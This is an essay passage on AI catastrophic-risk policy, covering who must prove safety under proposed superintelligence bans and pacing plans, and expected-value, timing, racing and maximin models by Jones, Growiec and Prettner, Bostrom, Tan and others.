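Some philosophers hope that a serious accident would persuade the public to support a ban. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would be using the victims as a means to an end. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change policy but not so bad that humanity couldn't recover. If AI gradually makes institutions more fragile, they may fail without a warning accident first.

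### Who has to prove what

Governments can restrict AI without agreeing on a probability of catastrophe, and the American government has already done so. On June 12, 2026, it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Recent proposals for more lasting rules don't specify a probability either. They differ in what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

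The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, puts the whole burden on those who want to build superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. Scientists may never reach a consensus about a system that nobody is allowed to build, so the ban could last indefinitely unless they can learn enough from weaker systems. But because the letter concerns only superintelligence, a country could follow it and keep the benefits of existing AI. That makes it easier to satisfy Rawls's condition that the chooser care little about further gains, except for people who expect the greatest benefits to come from superintelligence.

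Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Under such a ban, the government has to show that a system has a listed trait, not that it is dangerous. The magazine *Reason* objected in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI. If so, the ban would take away benefits that people already have, and its supporters could no longer say that it sacrifices little. The bill has not become law. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

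Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposes requiring developers to assess their models' risks and let outsiders test them, and allowing the government to block risky training. He also suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Developers would have to produce evidence, but the government could stop training only if it decided the training was too risky, so work would probably continue in doubtful cases.

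David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, published by Axios in December 2026. The phrase means that companies have turned regulation to their advantage. A large developer can afford testing more easily than a small one, but this objection is about who pays for the evidence rather than whether to ask for it.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Companies would stop at the limit by default, including when the evidence is inconclusive. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that they suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text.

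Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. These flaws matter more here than they would under Amodei's plan, because the measure determines when a company has to show that its model is safe. A company whose model scored below the limit could release it without doing so, however dangerous the model's other abilities were.

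The proposals that involve waiting also depend on what people do with the time. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Such a short delay could still be worthwhile if the company learned something that changed its decision. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have recently built models to try to calculate how much delay is worth its drawbacks.

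## 2024 to 2026: expected-value models of advanced AI

Bostrom and Jones use expected value, as do other economists who have built similar models. Their conclusions range from stopping AI development immediately to launching a superintelligence that is more likely than not to kill everyone. Different estimates of the risk explain part of this range, but much of it depends on how much the modellers think people could gain and whose gains and losses they count.

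### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asked when a society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In the earlier working paper (Jones 2023), he supposed that each year of using advanced AI would raise consumption by 10% and carry a 1% risk of human extinction. He called the risk figure "completely made up" and used it to illustrate the trade-off.

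The amount Americans will pay to reduce small risks of death suggests that a year of life is worth about six times average annual consumption. A 1% annual risk of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and a 2% risk is as bad as losing 12%. Since the AI adds 10% to consumption, people should use it if the risk is 1% but stop immediately if it is 2%.

With a 1% risk, people should keep using the AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. How soon they reach that point depends on their aversion to risk, measured as in Weitzman's argument. If their risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If it is 2 or more, extra consumption soon adds so little that well-being approaches a ceiling.

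| Aversion to risk | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Economists use all three values of risk aversion, but raising the value from 1 to 2 lowers the acceptable chance of extinction from one in three to one in 25. This is because risk aversion of 2 puts a ceiling on how much consumption can add to the value of life. If life at today's level of consumption is worth 6, life with unlimited consumption is worth only 7, so even infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of extinction.

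Longer lives differ from higher consumption, because even someone with everything money can buy may want more years to enjoy it. If AI halved death rates and so doubled the time people had left, someone who cared only about her expected years of life would accept a risk of extinction of up to 50%, even with no increase in consumption. Jones found that such gains could make large extinction risks acceptable even to people whose risk aversion would otherwise make them very cautious.

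### When almost no risk is acceptable

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare an economy that humans still run, growing at 1.75% a year, with one that AI has taken over, growing at between 5% and 40%. They ask what risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for humanity would accept in exchange for the faster growth. With risk aversion of 1, the planner would accept a risk of between about 5% and 91%, depending on the growth rate and on how heavily the planner discounts the future. With risk aversion of 2, the planner would never accept more than about one in 75,000, and they conclude that the planner would often prefer not to build such AI.

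Jones's planner, with the same risk aversion, accepts a 4% risk. The gap comes largely from different assumptions about how far people's consumption already exceeds the level at which life is no better than death. In Jones's model, people consume seven times that level. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people consume about 47,000 times that level, which would be roughly right if a person could survive on a dollar a year. People that rich have almost nothing left to gain from growth. For growth of 30% and a discount rate of 1% a year, Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts a risk of 0.0007%. Putting Jones's figure of seven into their formula raises this to nearly 5%.

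With risk aversion of 1, growth of 40% and a discount rate of 5% a year, the planner would accept an AI certain to wipe out humanity if it took more than about 27 years to do so. Without discounting, no economic boom could make up for certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner also doubt that a planner will make the decision. It may fall to a few heads of AI companies, whose careers suggest that they are less averse to risk than most people.

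### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large.

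Let s be the share of national income that a society spends on reducing the risk. At the best level of spending,

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first uses a deliberately low figure of 0.01, so that 1% more spending would turn a risk of 1% into one of 0.9999%. He puts the risk itself at 1%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is roughly 180 times the average person's yearly consumption of $56,000. This gives

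0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

On these figures, a country should spend a little under 2% of its income on making AI safer.

His full model leads to a much larger sum. It assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that money can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Most of the increase from 1.8% comes from the assumed effectiveness, which is about 0.28 at this level of spending instead of 0.01. Nobody has measured how much a given sum would reduce the risk, so there is little evidence for choosing between the two figures.

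| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of output |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| At most 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |
| Risk of 0.1% | Nothing |

Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs. In most of those runs, the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it, so even the first dollar was better spent elsewhere. The average is therefore a poor guide for a government that doubts whether safety research works. Such a government might first fund enough research to find out.

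The sums are large partly because Jones leaves out the option of not building AI. In the running example, a government that expects the technology to arrive regardless would pay up to 5.05 to halve a 1% risk of catastrophe, which is more than half of what it hopes to gain from it. If it could also ban the technology, it would pay at most 3.95, because above that price a ban would be better.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

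Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) takes the point about longer lives much further, considering only the interests of people alive now. In response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Bostrom argues that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence, since disease, ageing and other misfortunes already kill 170,000 people a day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can have a dangerous operation now or die of the disease later. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player risks a healthy life for very little.

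He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left. A superintelligence that shared human goals might cure ageing, so that everyone faced the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. At about 0.07% a year, this would give an average of 1,400 more years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

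which is true for any x below about 97%. If medicine improved much less, and the average rose only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%.

The threshold of 9 / 1,010 in the running example comes from the same calculation. Bostrom's threshold is 1,360 / 1,400, because he counts the death of everyone on Earth as a loss of 40 years per person and success as a gain of 1,360 years. Someone who objects to his result is therefore objecting to these payoffs, not to expected-value reasoning.

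Jonas had also compared humanity to a patient, but reached the opposite conclusion, that its doctors should refuse a promising cure that might kill it. His patient was humanity as a whole, which will not die of old age because new people keep being born. The other comparison concerns the people now alive, all of whom will die without some medical breakthrough.

### How long to wait

Launching later, when the AI is safer, is a more useful option than launching now or never. Suppose an immediate launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and research cuts this risk by a tenth each year. Waiting for the first year removes two percentage points of risk. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, each losing an 80% chance of a very long life, so the loss from waiting is also about two points. Because the gain and the loss are almost equal from the start, the best delay under Bostrom's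 formula is only eight months.

The next table shows how the answer changes with the speed of research and with a 3% annual discount on future years of life.

| Risk at the start | Yearly cut in the risk | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 0% | None | Never launch |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
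| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

Without discounting, the longest delays come when safety research moves at a moderate speed. Fast research soon makes the AI safe enough, while slow research achieves too little to justify the deaths during a long wait. Discounting lengthens many of the delays because most of the 1,400 expected years lie in the distant future. At 3% a year, they are worth only about 33 years, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. Discounting alone lowers the 97% limit to 44%.

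Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. The best delays become shorter if life after the launch would also be better, and somewhat longer if people dislike gambling with the years they already have. He also expects safety research to speed up once developers have a finished system to study, then slow down as they run out of easier problems. In most versions of the model, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely.

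Developers can also learn most during a pause at that stage. In one version of the model, they test the system repeatedly, launch soon if it keeps passing and wait if it fails, which is another case of option value. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found a related reason for patience in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). As Jones describes their result, delaying a technology with very large benefits and costs can be best if the costs are irreversible.

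Bostrom doesn't recommend any particular policy, and lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Countries might continue in secret. Computing power might build up during the pause and cause a sudden leap when it ended. Governments might create a system of control that was hard to dismantle, or extend a short pause until it became permanent. These dangers weaken the case for a pause and, by his own reasoning, also the case for racing to the point where a pause is most useful. If governments and companies then couldn't stop, people would have hurried towards the danger without getting the benefit of the pause.

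### Average lifespans and the survival of humanity

Many critics object that Bostrom leaves out future people. This matters a lot because his model favours haste on the grounds that 2.5% of living people die each year. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would replace that figure with the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. Binder (2021) modelled this kind of trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. Binder also found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

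Suppose again that the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. To give humanity the best chance of survival, people should wait 29 years and launch when the risk from AI is about 0.9%. In Bostrom's version they wait eight months and launch at about 19%. If the other dangers had a 1% chance of ending humanity each year, the best delay for survival would be eight years. Future people are therefore a strong reason to launch later, but not necessarily a reason never to launch, since they too might want the longer lives.

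In a comment on the online version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader considered a compromise for the same case, in which people alive today would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. They would then wait 11 years before launch instead of eight months. They could still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the chance of extinction at launch would be about 6%. On Bostrom's own assumptions, even a modest concern for future generations therefore justifies a much longer wait.

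Another objection is that average lifespan doesn't distinguish human extinction from a disaster that leaves survivors. Under Bostrom's formula, a 97% chance that everyone dies is as bad as a policy certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. A reader pointed out that nearly everyone would find the second policy horrible, but that it is still better than the first because the survivors could continue the species. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random group may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that some people also care about unequal outcomes. These are good reasons to reject the second policy, but they don't explain why a comparison of the two should ignore the survivors.

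In the same exchange, Bostrom denied that he was presenting a 97% risk as "acceptable". He claimed only that, under his stated assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level. He was correcting people who argue as if any large risk from AI must lower life expectancy.

The inputs are also guesses, and Bostrom says he picked the figure of 1,400 years "somewhat arbitrarily". The average also depends on who receives the treatment. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average human life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and the limit would fall from 97% to about one in 78,000. Some readers asked why he gave so little attention to other ways of prolonging life, such as medical research that doesn't depend on superintelligence. He agreed that progress there would be a reason to wait longer. If death rates were already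 low, fewer people would die during the wait.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that Bostrom has also misjudged what living people want. Many of them care about their descendants and humanity's future, and Häggström thinks an average person would rudely refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. He objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. He also accuses Bostrom of preparing a retreat. Readers will remember the case for haste, Häggström says, but Bostrom can answer critics by saying that he was only working out what follows from one point of view.

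Bostrom has answered similar criticism in the comments. He says he would not endorse this point of view all things considered, but that it may be part of a reasonable ethical position and so is worth studying separately. He thinks governments in practice care much more about their present citizens than about people in the distant future. On consent, he replies that a patient decides whether to have an operation but still benefits from knowing the odds, and that one can calculate the odds without settling who should decide.

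This is a fair defence of the calculations, since anyone can change the assumptions and repeat them, but a weaker defence of the comparison with surgery. Bostrom's conclusions present that comparison as the appropriate one without adding that it holds only if future people don't count. Häggström, too, is only guessing about public opinion. One of Bostrom's defenders cited a survey in which people who were asked directly did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad, but people who hold that view can still refuse to risk extinction.

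### Racing under a shared risk

The models so far have a single decision-maker, who can wait without worrying that someone else will launch first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) considers rivals who are already racing, where the winner takes nearly all the benefits but a catastrophe would ruin everyone.

Suppose two countries are close to deploying the technology in the running example, with a 5% risk of catastrophe. The first to deploy it gets 10 if all goes well, and the other gets nothing. A catastrophe costs each of them 1,000. Deploying first is worth

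0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5,

which is much worse than a ban. But for a country that expects its rival to deploy, coming second is worth −50. Each country therefore does better by hurrying, although both would prefer that nobody deployed it. The expected loss of 50 is the same whichever of them goes first, so it cancels out of the comparison. Even if the catastrophe were a thousand times worse, both would still hurry. Tan calls the conditions in which rivals deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

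The result depends on each side assuming that the other will go ahead. In a 2025 model that Tan discusses, Abraham, Kavner and Moon instead let the rivals choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. They found that both can hold back indefinitely if the harm from a misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. With the same numbers as before, a country whose rival holds back gets 1 by also holding back and −40.5 by deploying, so neither has a reason to break an agreement while it can see that the other is keeping it. Whether a worse catastrophe restrains the rivals therefore depends on how much they trust or can check each other.

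Tan proposes two remedies for a race that has already begun. One is to make the winner share the prize. If each country received half, going first and going second would both be worth −45.25, and neither country would have a reason to hurry. The other is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, since a cost that falls on the deployer alone does not cancel out. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, but Tan argues that fear of liability would make developers more careful about both survivable failures and extinction, because they can't tell in advance which a failure will cause. Both remedies require enforcement, which may be difficult if, as Tan assumes, the winner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

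### What counts as the worst case?

Applying maximin to a technology that might kill everyone requires saying which outcome is the worst. The rule seems to favor not building the technology, but Bostrom claims that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

If officials measure outcomes by the years that living people have left, the worst result of building a superintelligence is zero years, and the result of not building one is about 40. Maximin then forbids building one even if the risk is one in a million and success would give people 1,400 years. As with Harsanyi's job in Chicago, Rawls would not have used maximin here, because people offered such long lives would care a lot about the gain.

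If the worst case is defined as everyone now alive eventually dying, it is certain without the technology and possible with it, so the worst outcomes are equal and maximin favours neither choice. An official who broke the tie by comparing the better outcomes would build the technology, because only that offers a chance of avoiding those deaths. But this definition treats dying tomorrow as no worse than dying at 90, which hardly anyone believes.

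For most people who want a ban, the worst case is the end of humanity. Ordinary deaths don't cause that, so Bostrom's point about them doesn't affect this argument. Maximin then favours a ban, but only if officials can dismiss as unrealistic every other danger to humanity that a superintelligence might have prevented, such as an engineered pandemic. Otherwise the worst case is the same with or without a ban.

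Extinction may not be the worst possible outcome. One of Bostrom's readers feared that a few powerful people might use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Under maximin, that fear would count against building AI even if researchers could guarantee that it would never act against its owners' wishes. But preventing everyone from building AI might also require a very powerful government, and Bostrom lists a slide towards totalitarian rule among the dangers of a pause. Officials could reasonably think that AI would make such a tyranny more likely than a ban would, but under maximin that difference in likelihood would not count.
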